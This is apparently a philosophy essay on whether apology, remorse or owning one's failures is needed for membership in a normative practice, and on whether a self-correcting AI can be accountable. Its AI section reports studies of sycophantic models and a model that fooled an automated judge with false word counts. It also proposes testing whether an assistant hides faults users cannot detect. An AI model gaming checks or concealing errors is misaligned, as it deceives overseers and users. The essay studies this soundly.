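# Whether apology and remorse are necessary for membership in a normative practice

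## What the question asks

A normative practice is a shared activity, such as promising, asserting or driving, whose participants hold one another to norms. When someone breaks a norm, others object, ask for an explanation or demand better. Anyone who answers to the norms in this way is a member of the practice, unlike something the participants only manage or repair. In human practices, participants also expect a member who has broken a norm to take responsibility, apologise and show remorse. It is much less clear whether membership depends on any of this. An agent that recognised its errors and reliably corrected them, but never apologised, might be an impolite member or not a member at all.

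The question belongs to ethics and the theory of responsibility, and it has recently come up about AI systems. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues that an AI system can be accountable if it holds strong enough commitments to the relevant norms. He then considers the objection that agents with commitments must be prepared to own up to their failures, which a capacity for self-correction does not guarantee. This objection is not specific to machines.

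### What can follow a failure

Suppose Anna tells Ben, without checking, that the last train home leaves at 11.40. It actually leaves at 11.10, and Ben has to pay for a taxi. Anyone who asserts something ought to have grounds for it, and Anna has none.

She may notice the error by learning that the train leaves at 11.10, yet not see that she should not have named a time. She may correct the error by sending the right time to another friend who travels tomorrow, or by looking things up in future. Correction changes what she believes or does, and she can do it without saying anything to Ben. If she pays for the taxi, she compensates him. Repair consists of correction, compensation and precautions against a repetition, and it can all happen without anybody admitting anything, as when an insurer settles a claim without conceding fault.

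Anna acknowledges her mistake to Ben when she tells him that she gave him the wrong time and had not checked it. She can do this coldly. For example, she might admit every fact and add that he should have looked it up himself.

People often use "regret", "guilt" and "remorse" interchangeably. One can regret anything that went badly. Ben regrets the evening too, and a railway company can regret any inconvenience. Guilt is narrower. Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, describes it as the feeling that one has failed to respect a moral demand and that others rightly blame one for it. On this account, people naturally express guilt by acknowledging fault, apologising and making amends. Remorse is the pained recognition of having wronged someone. It concerns Ben and what she did to him, whereas guilt concerns the demand and the blame. People usually feel guilt and remorse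 together.

An apology is an act addressed to the wronged party that both acknowledges the wrong as one's own and disowns it. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, finds the same two elements in asking for forgiveness, where the offender admits having shown an attitude that others might properly resent and repudiates it for the future. Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, illustrates why the address matters by imagining a victim who comes upon an admission of guilt and an expression of sincere regret in the wrongdoer's diary. She has found remorse, or something near it, but not an apology, because nobody offered her one that she could accept or refuse.

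Many accounts include more in the definition of apology. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Apology*, there is growing agreement that an authentic apology between individuals includes remorse, along with acknowledgement, responsibility and an intention not to repeat the wrong. The entry does not make emotion a condition of authentic apologies by churches, professions or states. The richer definition may well be right about good apologies between individuals, but if remorse is part of what an apology is, nobody can apologise without it, and we cannot ask separately whether membership needs the act or the feeling. The thinner definition allows for cases in which someone apologises without remorse, and leaves the sincerity of each apology as a separate question.

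Owning a failure is the broadest of these notions. It means treating a violation as one's own and answering for it, with or without feeling or apology. If Anna says "that was my fault, what do I owe you?", she has owned the failure, whatever she feels. If she shrugs at Ben's complaint but quietly checks timetables for the rest of her life, she has repaired something without owning the failure, at least not to Ben.

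### Participants and objects of management

Membership is harder to define, and most recent discussion starts from Strawson's lecture on free will. The relevant part describes ordinary dealings between people. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I resent only the contempt. Resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings are reactive attitudes, which are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another. Related attitudes include indignation, which people feel on behalf of others, and self-reactive attitudes, which they have towards themselves, such as guilt, remorse, shame and a sense of obligation.

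Two kinds of plea can calm resentment. If Anna had told Ben the wrong train time because her timetable was misprinted, he would have nothing to resent, but he would still treat her as someone he can hold to her word. If Anna were five years old, the plea would concern Anna herself. Ben would not resent her, but he would stop relying on her for train times. Strawson calls this the objective attitude, which means seeing someone as a thing to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". One can fight or even negotiate with such a person, but only pretend to quarrel or reason with them. The opposite is the participant attitude, an involvement that leaves a person open to resentment and gratitude.

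The objective attitude can include pity and some kinds of love, while resentment and indignation are ways of continuing to treat an offender as a member, so the contrast is not between harshness and kindness. Exemption also has drawbacks. Fleig-Goldstein, drawing on a debate between Daniel Dennett and Gregg Caruso, notes that a driver who pleads incompetence may escape the speeding fine but lose the licence. Managing a person does not imply that the person is not a member. Strawson points out that people sometimes take the objective view of perfectly normal adults, out of curiosity, as a matter of policy, or to escape the strain of involvement. Parents also shift between the two stances toward their children for years.

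Strawson ties membership in the moral community to susceptibility to a fairly wide range of self-reactive attitudes, and does not require a pang of remorse after each offence. Someone "wholly impervious" to these attitudes, he writes, appears to us as lacking moral sense, and to the extent that we see an agent that way, we do not see a member of the moral community. This is probably the best textual support for the claim that remorse is necessary, but it is limited because the attitudes include feeling bound and feeling "at least responsible". A person who felt obligations keenly but never felt remorse would not be wholly impervious. Later in the lecture, Strawson discusses offenders who accept their punishment as just, and denies that "remorseful pangs" always or commonly accompany this acceptance.

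Darwall gives the participant stance more structure. Suppose someone is standing on your foot. You might get him to move by making him see that you are in pain. He then has a reason that anyone able to relieve the pain would share, and you could give it to him by whimpering as well as by speaking. Or you might demand that he move. If he accepts the demand as valid, he accepts your authority to make it and your standing to complain if he stays put. Darwall calls the reason given by such a demand second-personal, because it depends on one person's authority to address a claim to another.

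Only some agents can receive such reasons. I can advise you to take your medicine without supposing that you can see why, because you can follow advice on trust. But it makes little sense to blame someone for ignoring a reason that he could not appreciate even when others pointed it out. Darwall argues that to hold someone responsible is to suppose that he can hold himself responsible, by recognising the authority behind the demand and acting on it. Second-personal competence is this ability to recognise another's demand as a reason and be moved by it, and Ben's complaint assumes that Anna has it.

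The definition mentions neither apology nor pain, but Darwall also says that feeling guilty is itself part of holding oneself responsible. It may not be an indispensable part. Someone might concede the complaint, pay for the taxi, change her habits and feel little, and it would be odd to say that she had not responded to Ben's demand.

### What a commitment requires

Both philosophers are describing agents whom others can call to account. An agent might be subject to norms in a more modest way, just by being committed to them. In *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, a summary of a 2006 book on how people know their own minds, Bilgrami (2010) contrasts commitments with dispositions. A desire to smoke may be an urge, which is a disposition, or a view about what one ought to do, which is a commitment. These are different states even when one person has both. If I never act on a supposed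 urge, even when conditions are right, that casts doubt on whether I have it. But I may still have a commitment that I often fail to live up to, though it requires me to try to do better.

Bilgrami's main example is a woman who sincerely says she believes that her health is fine, but whose behaviour shows an anxiety she does not recognise. He argues that she keeps her commitment to that belief as long as she is prepared to accept criticism and try to do better if she becomes aware of the mismatch. This preparedness is enough even if she never has occasion to act on it.

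Fleig-Goldstein quotes a fuller wording from an earlier essay by Bilgrami, in which a committed agent must be prepared "minimally to be self-critical or to be accepting of criticism from another", and prepared to do better. Bilgrami counts these responses as reactive attitudes, so a committed agent is not indifferent to its own failures. But either self-criticism or accepting criticism is enough. An agent can meet the condition by criticizing itself in private or by accepting a rebuke without visible distress, and the condition does not mention apology.

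Apology cannot be a condition of commitment in general, because Bilgrami's commitments include ordinary beliefs. If I believe there is a table in front of me, I am committed to believing that there is something in front of me. When I miss an implication like that, I have usually wronged nobody, so there is no one to apologise to. Compatibly with this, Darwall holds that reason requires us not to contradict what follows from known premises, but that other people gain the standing to demand this of us only in special settings, such as working out together what to believe. If apology is a condition of anything, it must be a condition of something that involves other people.

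### Three grades of membership

Membership therefore comes in at least three grades, and arguments about apology often shift from one to another. The lowest is bearing commitments, in Bilgrami's sense. The next is accountability, which is being a fitting target of demands, blame and calls for apology. The highest is full standing in the moral community, where an agent also makes demands of others, resents and forgives them, and feels guilt.

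A person can be committed to a norm without accepting that he is accountable to anyone for following it. Darwall imagines someone who scrupulously avoids stepping on other people's feet, and gives the norm supreme weight, but denies that he answers to anyone for keeping it, even to God. On Darwall's view, this person cannot consistently think that others have a right to his care or that he is morally obligated to take it. But if he could recognise a complaint as valid and merely refuses to, he has the competence that accountability presupposes. He is then not exempt from blame, and someone whose foot he does step on may reasonably resent him.

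The literature explicitly ties full standing to feeling. LeBar (2019), in *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, describes a view he thinks is widely held among philosophers who see morality as what people owe to one another. On this view, members of the moral community must be able to engage other moral agents with the full range of reactive attitudes, not just respond to moral reasons. He also reports that Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess require a capacity for guilt and indignation, among other conditions, for "fully fledged" moral agency. If full standing means this, some version of the necessity claim is true by definition. LeBar suggests adding apology to Strawson's list of attitudes, which would make the same true of apology. The remaining dispute is mostly about accountability, which nobody has defined in a way that settles the question.

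### The versions of the necessity claim

"Apology and remorse are necessary for membership" can mean that members must apologise, that they must feel remorse, or that they must take responsibility for their failures before others. Each requirement can concern what a member actually does or feels after a failure (performance) or what a member is able to do or feel (capacity). Each of the resulting six claims has its own kind of counterexample.

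| Supposed requirement | Counterexample to the performance version | Counterexample to the capacity version |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | A member who wrongs someone and does not apologise | A member who is unable to apologise |
| Remorse | A member who wrongs someone and feels none | A member who is unable to feel it |
| Owning the failure before others | A member who refuses to answer for a wrong | A member who is unable to answer to anyone |

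The performance versions are hard to defend if they concern single failures. Suppose Anna never apologises for the train. Ben may resent her for weeks, but on Strawson's account resentment is how participants treat one another, so he is still treating her as a participant rather than managing her. A defender could say instead that someone who never apologises for anything eventually loses membership. But the natural explanation of why this pattern matters is that it is evidence of an incapacity, and in that case membership depends on the capacity rather than the performance.

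Lacking the capacity to apologise is different from lacking the opportunity. A man whose victim has died has no opportunity to apologise to her, but nobody concludes that he has left the moral community. The inability that would matter for membership is one in the agent, such as an inability to see that anyone is owed an answer.

The most promising argument for a capacity version combines two of Darwall's points. He says that breaking a promise gives the other party standing to claim an apology, and that a demand makes sense only if its target can respond to it as a reason. So anyone we can properly ask for an apology must be able to give one. The step from there to accountability in general is weak. Ben can demand that Anna answer for what she said without demanding an apology, and an agent who conceded the complaint and put things right would have responded to his demand. The argument therefore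 better supports requiring the capacity to own a failure than the capacity to apologise, and it gives little support to requiring the capacity for remorse.

Some versions also imply others, so a single case can refute more than one. If members need not be able to apologise, then they need not apologise. The reverse does not hold, so a member who could apologise but stubbornly refuses does not refute the capacity version. An apology, as defined above, is one way of owning a failure. A member who could own nothing before others would therefore refute both the owning requirement and the apology requirement, whereas a member who owns failures without apologising refutes only the apology requirement. Remorse is independent of owning a failure before others, since a person can feel remorse and answer to nobody, as the diary shows, or frankly admit a failure without feeling any remorse.

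A counterexample must also be of the right grade, and its agent must really be a member. The man who avoids feet shows that someone can have a commitment without being willing to own failures before others, but he doesn't show that accountability is possible without that willingness. An agent that apologises fluently and goes on as before may give us reason to doubt that apology is enough for membership, but it isn't evidence that members can do without apology. To test whether self-correction is enough, we need an agent that finds and fixes its own errors but that we would still, on reflection, only manage.

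## An AI system that corrects its errors but does not apologise

An AI system might correct its errors without ever apologising, because engineers can train the two behaviours separately. Fleig-Goldstein's January 2026 preprint comes close to arguing that such a system could be a full participant in a normative practice. He makes accountability depend on commitment to a norm rather than conformity to it. Accountability can't require perfect conformity, because we hold people accountable for breaking norms. Conformity isn't enough either, since a car may stay under the speed limit only because its engine is weak.

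He also wants a condition that engineers can test. He thinks looking inside the system for beliefs about what it ought to do will be infeasible for the foreseeable future. For example, classifiers trained to detect whether a language model takes a sentence to be true failed on changes as basic as negating the sentence. So he looks for a pattern of behaviour that a system shows if and only if it has a commitment.

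### Doing as well as one's limits allow

The pattern comes from a framework called resource rationality, which concerns how well an agent uses its limited memory, time and computation. Icard notes in *Resource Rationality* that theories of rational choice often abstract away from these limits. In Fleig-Goldstein's version, rationality is a relation between a strategy, a goal, an environment and a set of constraints. The strategy is what the system does, described by its behaviour. The tester chooses the goal and the environment. A constraint is any material fact about the system that impedes its performance, such as a small memory, hunger, or misleading text in a language model's context window (the text it can take into account when it replies).

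Let S(C) be the set of strategies available to a system with constraints C, and let V(s) be how well strategy s achieves the goal in the given environment. A strategy s in S(C) is resource-rational relative to C if V(s) is at least as high as V(t) for every t in S(C).

With enough constraints, anything counts as resource-rational. A chess program that plays badly may still be playing the best chess possible for a program with its memory, speed and inflexible code. The useful question is therefore which constraints we have to mention before the system's behaviour counts as the best available. For the answer to be informative, the tester must find a material fact that causes the errors, not just stipulate that the system belongs to a class of systems that make them.

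Meta-reflection is the capacity to stay resource-rational when the constraints change. Suppose a chess program uses the best heuristic for looking five moves ahead, and someone gives it enough computing power to look fifty moves ahead. If it keeps the old heuristic when a better one is available, it hasn't shown meta-reflection. An intervention can also add constraints. Suppose Anna's goal is to give people correct train times, which she normally looks up on her phone. If her battery dies, her best remaining options are to ask at the station or to say that she doesn't know. She shows meta-reflection under that intervention if she switches to one of these, but not if she starts guessing. The capacity is unbounded if it survives every intervention on the system's constraints and bounded if it survives only some.

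A change is a relevant intervention only if it gives the system something to adapt to. Someone who does equally well on a test after losing fifteen minutes has adapted, unlike someone who does equally well on paper of a different colour. When performance holds steady, the tester needs some sign of extra work, such as a change of tactics or a longer computing time, to tell that the system has adapted. With language models, the main intervention is a prompt. Telling a model that "strawberry" contains four Rs makes it harder for the model to count them correctly, because the false statement is now part of its state.

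Fleig-Goldstein claims that meta-reflection toward a goal is necessary and sufficient for being committed to it. The argument for necessity is that a system that gives up as soon as conditions get worse is only a "fair-weather friend". The argument for sufficiency is that a committed agent does its best whatever happens, persisting when things get harder and improving when it can, and a meta-reflective system does this.

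I think the sufficiency argument is incomplete. Persistence and improvement are ways of doing better, but Bilgrami's definition, which the paper adopts, also requires a readiness for criticism. The paper contains no separate argument that a system with these virtues will treat criticism as criticism, and the worry about apology arises from this gap.

The account is also very permissive about what can have commitments. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster would be committed to toasting if it worked while unplugged, fetched bread from the bread box and ordered more when the box was empty. He even grants that a stream that flows around obstacles has a weak commitment to running downhill, though a stream cannot apologise. But he does not think streams are responsible for anything, because responsibility requires sufficiently strong commitments to the relevant norms.

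### Comparing the strength of commitments

"Sufficiently strong" suggests a scale, but the paper's main example, about vegans, shows that there isn't one. Mara avoids animal products unless she is very hungry and nothing else is available, or unless refusing would be rude. Noor would refuse in both situations and would give in only if she were starving on a desert island. Olga would rather die. Call the constraints under which someone fails to keep to the diet her bounds:

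- Mara: {hunger with no alternative, social pressure, starvation}
- Noor: {starvation}
- Olga: { }

On this account, one commitment is stronger than another if its set of bounds is a proper subset of the other's. Noor is more committed than Mara because everything that breaks Noor's commitment also breaks Mara's, and some things break only Mara's. Olga is more committed than either.

Pia eats meat only when a restaurant serves nothing else, while Quinn eats it only to avoid social awkwardness. Neither set of bounds contains the other, so neither commitment is stronger, and they aren't equally strong either. Strength of commitment is therefore a partial order, meaning that it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

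Counting the bounds would rank every pair, but sometimes wrongly. Suppose Rosa would give in only to starvation or torture. She has two bounds and Quinn has one, so counting would make Quinn the more committed vegan. The subset rule avoids this mistake, but it doesn't rank Rosa above Quinn either, though most of us would. This seems to be a real weakness of the definition. It arises because the constraints are of different kinds. If only the number of days without food varied, anyone who gave in after two days would presumably also give in after five, so the sets would nest and we could rank everybody.

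The vegan example also bears on remorse. Imagine two vegans who would eat meat if they were starving on an island. One believes that this would be wrong and would do it anyway. The other believes that veganism has an exception for survival. Fleig-Goldstein proposes telling them apart by an intervention rather than by who feels guilty afterwards. If we strengthened their self-control, or boosted their motivation with vegan documentaries, the one who thinks it wrong might refuse the meat. The other would still eat it, because she was never falling short of her own standard. If this works, we can find out what someone's standards are without asking how she feels about breaking them. I am less sure about the documentaries, because they might persuade the second vegan that there should be no exception, which would change her commitment rather than reveal it.

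### Which failures undermine competence

There is no single scale of strength, so there can't be a minimum that every responsible agent must reach. Fleig-Goldstein instead sorts constraints into three classes according to how we judge the failures they cause. An agent is competent with respect to a norm if all of the agent's constraints are excusable or forgivable.

His examples are drivers who miss a change in the speed limit. One misses the sign because another car is overtaking illegally and dangerously, and she needs all her attention to stay safe. This is excusable: she broke the norm but isn't to blame. Another is emotionally overwhelmed by work. This is forgivable, so he deserves a ticket but should keep his licence. A third has a blood alcohol level of 0.12 and later does the same thing twice more. This undermines his competence, and he should lose his licence.

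These constraints differ mainly in how far the agent can improve. Nobody can acquire a perfect memory, so occasional forgetting is excusable. A constraint is forgivable if the agent can reasonably be expected to work on it, which is why many rules allow a few violations. Competence-undermining constraints prevent the agent from improving enough. Fleig-Goldstein sums up the consequence as "no capacity, no membership", and accepts that this rules out agents who are competent and blameworthy but beyond reform.

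Apology belongs most naturally with forgivable failures. Anna owes Ben an apology because she could easily have checked the time of the train. But whether she apologises does not affect how the account classifies her failure. If two overwhelmed drivers each get a ticket, one contrite and the other surly, their failures belong in the same class as long as both slow down in future. A failure is "forgivable" here if the agent can improve, whether or not the agent has done anything to ask for forgiveness.

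The paper's AI examples are now out of date. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, would often accept false corrections. Asked for 3 + 3, it would answer 6, but if the user insisted on 7, it might apologise and agree. GPT-4, released in 2023, kept to 6, which Fleig-Goldstein counts as meta-reflection and so as a genuine though bounded commitment to rational norms. His example of failure is from early 2024, when image generators asked for a room with no elephant would draw an elephant, apologise when the user complained, and draw another one. He notes that later models do better. These image generators are the opposite of the agent we are looking for, because they apologised but could not correct the error.

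Sticking to a correct sum is weaker evidence of commitment than it looks, because a system that never revised its answers would do the same. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave newer models factual questions along with a suggested answer that conflicted with the model's own. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from an apparently trustworthy source, such as a textbook. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 was much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct, and the source of the suggestion made less difference to its answers.

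Training a model to resist bad challenges can also make it less likely to accept good ones. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to keep its correct answers when a user pushed back without evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, this reduced unwarranted changes of answer by 33 percentage points, but it also reduced warranted corrections by about 50 points. A meta-reflective system would have to resist bad challenges and accept good ones, so a test that contains only bad challenges can't show whether a system is meta-reflective.

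### The objection from apology

Fleig-Goldstein himself raises the objection that meta-reflection doesn't guarantee owning up to mistakes, which language models often do badly. When a user points out a serious mistake, a model may reply "That's an excellent observation", as though the user had made an interesting point. Even models that fix the mistake can't reliably tell when an apology is in order. He concedes that it isn't clear whether more meta-reflection alone would solve the problem.

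He replies first that the sincerity of an apology depends on the agent's other commitments, such as a commitment to honesty rather than to keeping people happy, and that actions show these commitments better than words do. His second point is about selectivity. It is easy to train a model to apologise constantly, but harder for it to recognise an error as an error, given the task, the conversation so far and the agent's stated aims, and to respond accordingly. He says that meta-reflection is this capacity, and that only an agent which has it can take part meaningfully in practices of accountability.

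To see what selectivity involves, suppose a user asks an AI assistant to plan a conference dinner and challenges the plan ten times. Four of the challenges expose faults. The assistant added up the guest list wrongly, exceeded the stated budget, chose a restaurant whose website lists it as closed on Mondays, and ignored a nut allergy that the user had mentioned at the start. The other six add new information. Two more guests have accepted, the budget has gone up, a speaker's train will be late, the host would like a quieter room, taxi drivers have called a strike, and one guest has just become vegetarian.

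Three assistants all revise the plan correctly after every challenge and differ only in when they apologise. An assistant's hit rate is the share of real faults for which it apologises, and its false-alarm rate is the share of new points for which it apologises.

| Assistant | Apologies for the 4 faults | Apologies for the 6 new points | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always apologises | 4 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
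| Never apologises | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Apologises selectively | 3 | 1 | 75% | 17% |

The constant apologiser has a perfect hit rate, but its apologies carry no information because it apologised for all ten challenges, and only four exposed faults. When the selective assistant apologises, there is a real fault three times out of four, and when it doesn't, there is a fault one time in six. The relevant measure is the gap between these two rates, which is 58 percentage points for the selective assistant and zero for the others. An assistant that decided whether to apologise by tossing a coin would also have an expected gap of zero.

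Simply counting apt responses would be misleading. The assistant that never apologises responds aptly to six challenges out of ten, and the one that always apologises to four, but only because the user happened to raise six new points and four faults. If those numbers were swapped, the assistant that always apologises would score higher.

So Fleig-Goldstein is right that frequent apology is no sign of accountability. The behaviour of actual models also gives some reason to suspect this. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) found that models kept the original claim in 59% of the replies in which they apologised after a challenge.

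### Recognising a fault without owning it

A fourth assistant can tell faults from new points perfectly. It replies "Updated" to all ten challenges but acts differently on the two kinds. After the complaint about the nut allergy, it rereads the user's first message to see what else it missed, and from then on it checks every menu against the list of allergies. After the news of the taxi strike, it only changes the transport. It would have a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0% for recognising faults, but if we scored it on apologies, we couldn't tell it from the assistant that never apologises.

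The reply about selectivity does not answer the objection that meta-reflection is not enough for owning up. The reply is that apt apology is impossible without meta-reflection, and the silent assistant is a case in which both claims are true.

The official definition of meta-reflection concerns performance at a goal that the tester has chosen, so meta-reflection doesn't always call for an apology. One might object that it includes regulating one's response, as the reply says, and that a well-regulated response to a serious fault would be an apology. If the goal is a good plan for dinner, though, apologising doesn't contribute to it, and a system careful with its resources might well leave it out. If the goal also includes apologising for faults, a meta-reflective assistant will apologise at the right times, but only because the tester included apology in the goal.

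The point about sincerity doesn't solve the problem either. It explains well why a fluent apology from a system that is only trying to please shouldn't impress us. And if actions are better evidence of commitment than words, the silent assistant has a lot in its favour. But its actions show a commitment to making good plans, not to answering to the user or to the guest who might have eaten the nuts.

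Work on training AI systems suggests that a model can admit its failures accurately without performing any better. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to follow its answer with a separate report on whether it had complied with its instructions. The training rewarded the report only for honesty, and a model that admitted to cheating kept whatever reward the cheating had earned. In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to fool a weak automated judge by writing a false word count after each sentence. During training, the judge got worse at detecting failures in the answers, while the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. Confessing did not stop the model from cheating, and Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions report misbehaviour rather than prevent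 it. Confessions are also not apologies, because they are produced on request and are not addressed to anyone the model has let down.

At least one developer also lists owning mistakes separately from correcting them, and asks for both without painful remorse. In the constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic says it wants Claude to take ownership of its mistakes and try to learn from them, but that this doesn't require anxiety or "self-flagellation". According to *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the philosophical literature generally draws a related distinction between a duty of care for some task and an obligation to justify one's conduct with good reasons. An assistant that silently corrects its errors takes care over its task but doesn't justify its conduct.

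### Answering to others as a further commitment

If meta-reflection is only supposed to be sufficient for commitment to a norm, the silent assistant may not be a counterexample. An assistant that rereads its instructions after a complaint arguably accepts criticism in Bilgrami's sense. It would still be committed to planning dinners well, even if its silence were a failure of manners or accountability.

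Fleig-Goldstein also wants to say that a strong enough commitment makes a system accountable. The silent assistant is a serious problem for this claim, as is Darwall's man who avoids stepping on people's feet, because each is committed to a norm without being committed to answering for breaking it.

It matters a great deal whether the assistant is unwilling or unable to answer. Suppose the user asks, "Did you overlook the allergy?" One version of the assistant replies that it did, and that the allergy was in her first message. It volunteers nothing but acknowledges its failure when she asks, so I would call it a member of the practice with poor manners. Another version treats the question as one more request to check the plan, and replies that the menu now contains no nuts. It has taken in the information in her complaint but missed the demand. Darwall's distinction fits this case well, because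 this assistant would treat someone who demands that it move its foot the same way as someone who whimpers.

We could test whether an AI system answers to people, as well as correcting its errors, by holding the information fixed and changing who provides it. Suppose an assistant plans a dinner menu that includes something a guest is allergic to, and it learns of the mistake either from that guest or from a stranger who happened to see the menu. It should fix the menu in both cases, but it owes the guest an answer that it doesn't owe the stranger. If its behaviour never varied with the standing of the person complaining, it would be correcting errors without answering to anybody. Such an assistant is the case we need for testing whether self-correction is enough for membership in a normative practice. I think we would only manage it, rather than treat it as a member, however good its menus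 were.

The obvious defence of the sufficiency claim is that answering for one's failures is itself one of the relevant norms. On this view, a driver must be committed to stopping for the police as well as to the speed limit, and an assistant must be committed to acknowledging its faults to the people they affect as well as to good plans. The silent assistant lacks the second commitment, so it isn't accountable and is no longer a counterexample.

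One can save any sufficiency claim by adding whatever condition was missing, so this addition needs an independent reason. It has one, because normative practices consist partly of people holding one another to norms. That makes a norm of answering complaints part of the practice in a way that a norm of being cheerful is not. The addition also doesn't start a regress. If the assistant brushes off a complaint, the user can complain about that, and the same norm requires the assistant to answer.

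The revised claim is weaker than the one a reader might have taken from the paper. An agent that corrects its own errors in a task is no longer accountable in that task for that reason alone. It must also commit to answering for those errors, and it can honour that commitment by saying "Yes, I missed that, and here is what I have changed". Someone who thinks that members must apologise or feel remorse would need another argument.

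A system might acknowledge its faults only to keep its users happy. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system which recycles to seem virtuous, as part of a plan to deceive people, has a bounded commitment to recycling, and he would presumably say the same here. The system would be committed to answering for its faults, but only as a means to appeasement. That seems too weak for accountability, but his account lets us explain why. We can change the conditions so that admitting fault no longer pleases anyone, and see whether the system still does it.

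Shapira and colleagues ran a similar test on a different behaviour. They told models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would, and found that a user's false belief influenced the answers about equally in both cases. A test of owning up could give the assistant a fault that the user hasn't noticed, give it something to lose by mentioning the fault, and leave the user no way of finding out. If the assistant kept quiet, its commitment to answering for its errors would be limited, and we would have to decide whether that limit is forgivable, as it often is in people, or whether it undermines the assistant's competence.

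## A broken promise, with and without an apology

Tom promises to drive his friend Ruth to the airport at five in the morning. The night before, he goes to a party, decides he would rather stay, and switches off his phone. Ruth misses her flight and buys another ticket for £180. A week later, Tom pays £180 into her bank account. In the years that follow, he keeps every promise he makes, and Ruth comes to rely on him completely. His sister once told her that he felt wretched about the airport, but Tom has never mentioned it.

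Tom has corrected himself about as well as anyone could. He has made good the loss and changed his conduct, and nobody would say that his friends merely manage him. But many people in Ruth's position would feel that something was missing. Bennett (2022), in *What Goes On When We Apologize?*, imagines someone who trusts a friend again and is sure the friend is sorry, but still can't feel quite right about the friendship because the friend won't say so. Bennett takes this dissatisfaction as evidence that an apology does something that remorse, repayment and reform do not. A theory of apology should either identify what that is or explain the dissatisfaction away. If the missing thing were something that every member of a practice must supply, Tom's membership would be in doubt.

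### Expressing a feeling

One obvious answer is that Tom has never expressed his regret to Ruth. This answer comes from J. L. Austin, who pointed out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that someone who says "I apologise" is usually making an apology, not describing one. If Tom says it to a stranger whom he mistakes for Ruth, he hasn't apologised to her, and Austin calls this a misfire. If he says it to Ruth without the feelings an apology calls for, he has still apologised, but insincerely, which Austin calls an abuse of the procedure.

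John Searle classed apologies as expressives, which are speech acts that express a psychological state rather than report it, as "ouch" expresses pain. An apology expresses regret, but on Searle's view a speaker can express a state he doesn't have. So the public act is enough for an apology, though a sincere apology also requires feeling regret.

It is less clear why expressing regret should matter so much to someone who already knows about it. Helmreich (2015), in *The Apologetic Stance*, compares reporting a feeling to slipping a note under the door about which room is lit, and expressing it to opening the blinds. Expressing a feeling makes a person vulnerable, and that may be worth something to Ruth. But Helmreich doubts that this vulnerability explains what apologies do. Suppose Tom decides to apologise and waits outside Ruth's office. As she comes out, he notices that he feels nothing,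 though he is sure that he wronged her and owes her an apology. If apologising means displaying a pang of regret, he ought to let her walk past. That can't be right, since the apology is already years late. If regret is instead only the opinion that he acted wrongly and the wish that he hadn't, expressing it achieves no more than stating it.

This dilemma leaves out emotions that last without being felt at every moment. A man can sincerely tell his wife that he loves her while hunting for his keys. Tom's regret could similarly include a tendency to wince whenever someone mentions airports, and he could express that regret when he isn't wincing. A weaker version of Searle's account could then still be true, in which a sincere apology requires that the speaker be prone to feel regret, whatever he feels as he speaks.

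Lindblom (2020), in *Apology and Sincerity*, defines sincerity without reference to feeling. He describes quarrels in which he said sorry and was happy to repeat it, while the others insisted that he hadn't meant it. Nobody could settle the matter by inspecting his mind. He concludes that sincerity is a match between what people say and what they go on to do, because an apology commits the speaker to a view of the injustice, his part in it, the norm he broke and what he intends. If Tom said sorry and then told their friends that Ruth should have booked a taxi, he would be going back on his word, however bad he felt. The view is less convincing about a man who apologises to win a bet and afterwards happens to behave well, since we would still want to say that he didn't mean it.

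### Siding with the rule

The sociologist Erving Goffman was more interested in what an apology shows than in what lies behind it. In *Relations in Public* (1971), he describes an apology as a gesture in which the offender splits himself into a part that is guilty of the offence and a part that dissociates itself from the offence and sides with the rule. In the fullest version, the offender shows embarrassment, makes clear he knows what people expected of him, condemns both his conduct and the self that behaved that way, promises to do better and offers restitution.

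An apology opens what Goffman calls a remedial interchange. When someone steps on a stranger's foot and says sorry, the stranger says that it's all right, the offender may thank him, and the stranger may add that it was nothing. Goffman distinguishes showing one's attitude to a rule from compensating a loss, and Tom's bank transfer only compensated the loss. Because he hasn't apologized, Ruth also has no chance to tell him that it's all right. If she brings up the airport herself, she risks seeming to hold a grudge over money that he repaid long ago.

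For Goffman, the public act is enough, so someone who convincingly faked remorse could complete the exchange. That works when a stranger steps on your foot, because nobody needs to know how sorry the stranger really is. A missed flight requires more. Goffman held that apologies are, or should be, proportional to the offence. Heritage, Raymond and Drew (2019) studied everyday conversations among American and British speakers of English and concluded that people treat proportionality as a norm even when they depart from it. If Tom had muttered "sorry about the airport" in passing, Ruth might have been more annoyed than she was by his silence.

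The "categorical" apology that the philosopher Nick Smith describes in *I Was Wrong* (2008) is at the opposite extreme from the case of the trodden foot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists its twelve features as the strictest account of an apology between individuals. Tom already meets some of them.

| How matters stand with Tom | Smith's features |
|---|---|
| In place without a word | Standing, since Tom caused the harm; reform and redress |
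| Possible in private | Endorsing the moral principles he broke; categorical regret, which is recognising the act as a moral failure; sincere intentions |
| Missing until he addresses Ruth | A corroborated record of the facts; accepting blame; identifying each harm; identifying the principle behind each harm; treating Ruth as someone to whom he can speak about morals; the apology itself; some expression of emotion |

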